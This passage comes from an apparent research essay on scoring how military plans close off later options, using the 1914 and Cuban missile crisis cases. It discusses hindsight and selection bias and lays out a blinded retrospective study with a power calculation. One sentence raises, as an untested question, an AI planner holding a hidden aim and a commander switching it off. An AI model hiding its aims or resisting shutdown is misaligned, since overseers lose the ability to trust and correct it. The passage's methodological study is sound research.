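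Hindsight also affects the estimates. On 20 October, the CIA director, John McCone, acknowledged that nobody knew for certain whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Soviet officials revealed decades later that some had. Anyone who knows this will find it hard not to give a lower estimate of the chance that an air strike or invasion would have stayed limited, even when trying to use only the evidence available that day.

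When a plan succeeds, people may overlook choices they would have criticised had it failed. The political scientist Robert Jervis observes that people do not agonise over responsibility for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, partly because Prussia won quickly. He thinks the debate about 1914 would also be very different if that war had ended quickly. If researchers look for lost options mainly after disasters, they will link lost options to disaster even if winning plans closed off just as many.

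The planners in both cases were also people who stated their aims. Moltke wanted to fight France first, and Taylor wanted to destroy the missiles. Neither case tests whether a score can reveal an AI planner's hidden aim, or what happens when a commander switches a planner off.

### What a fair retrospective study would need

Researchers should choose their cases by a fixed rule, such as selecting every major plan that certain headquarters approved over twenty years. That would include plans that closed options and succeeded, as well as cautious plans that failed because the commander waited too long.

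For each case, one group would collect documents written before the decision and remove names, places and dates. A second group, which did not know the outcome, would list the later orders, choose the baselines and estimate the attainabilities. The scorers should then name the event they think the documents describe, so that the researchers can analyse recognised cases separately. Almost any historian would recognise Cuba, so less famous operations would provide better evidence.

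To judge whether a score was correct, the researchers should check whether the leaders later tried to give one of the listed orders and whether their forces could carry it out. The Kaiser's demand to turn east is an example of such evidence. Victory is a poor measure because a commander can lose with many options open or win with none. Many lost options will leave no such evidence, so the researchers would need to find more cases than they could use.

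Suppose each usable case gives one yes-or-no prediction about whether the forces could carry out the order, and the true answers divide about evenly. The researchers would then need about 50 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a test that is right 70 per cent of the time from a coin toss, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They should also ask experienced officers to judge the same files without calculating a score. If the officers predicted the lost options as well as the test did, the score would have added nothing to their judgement.
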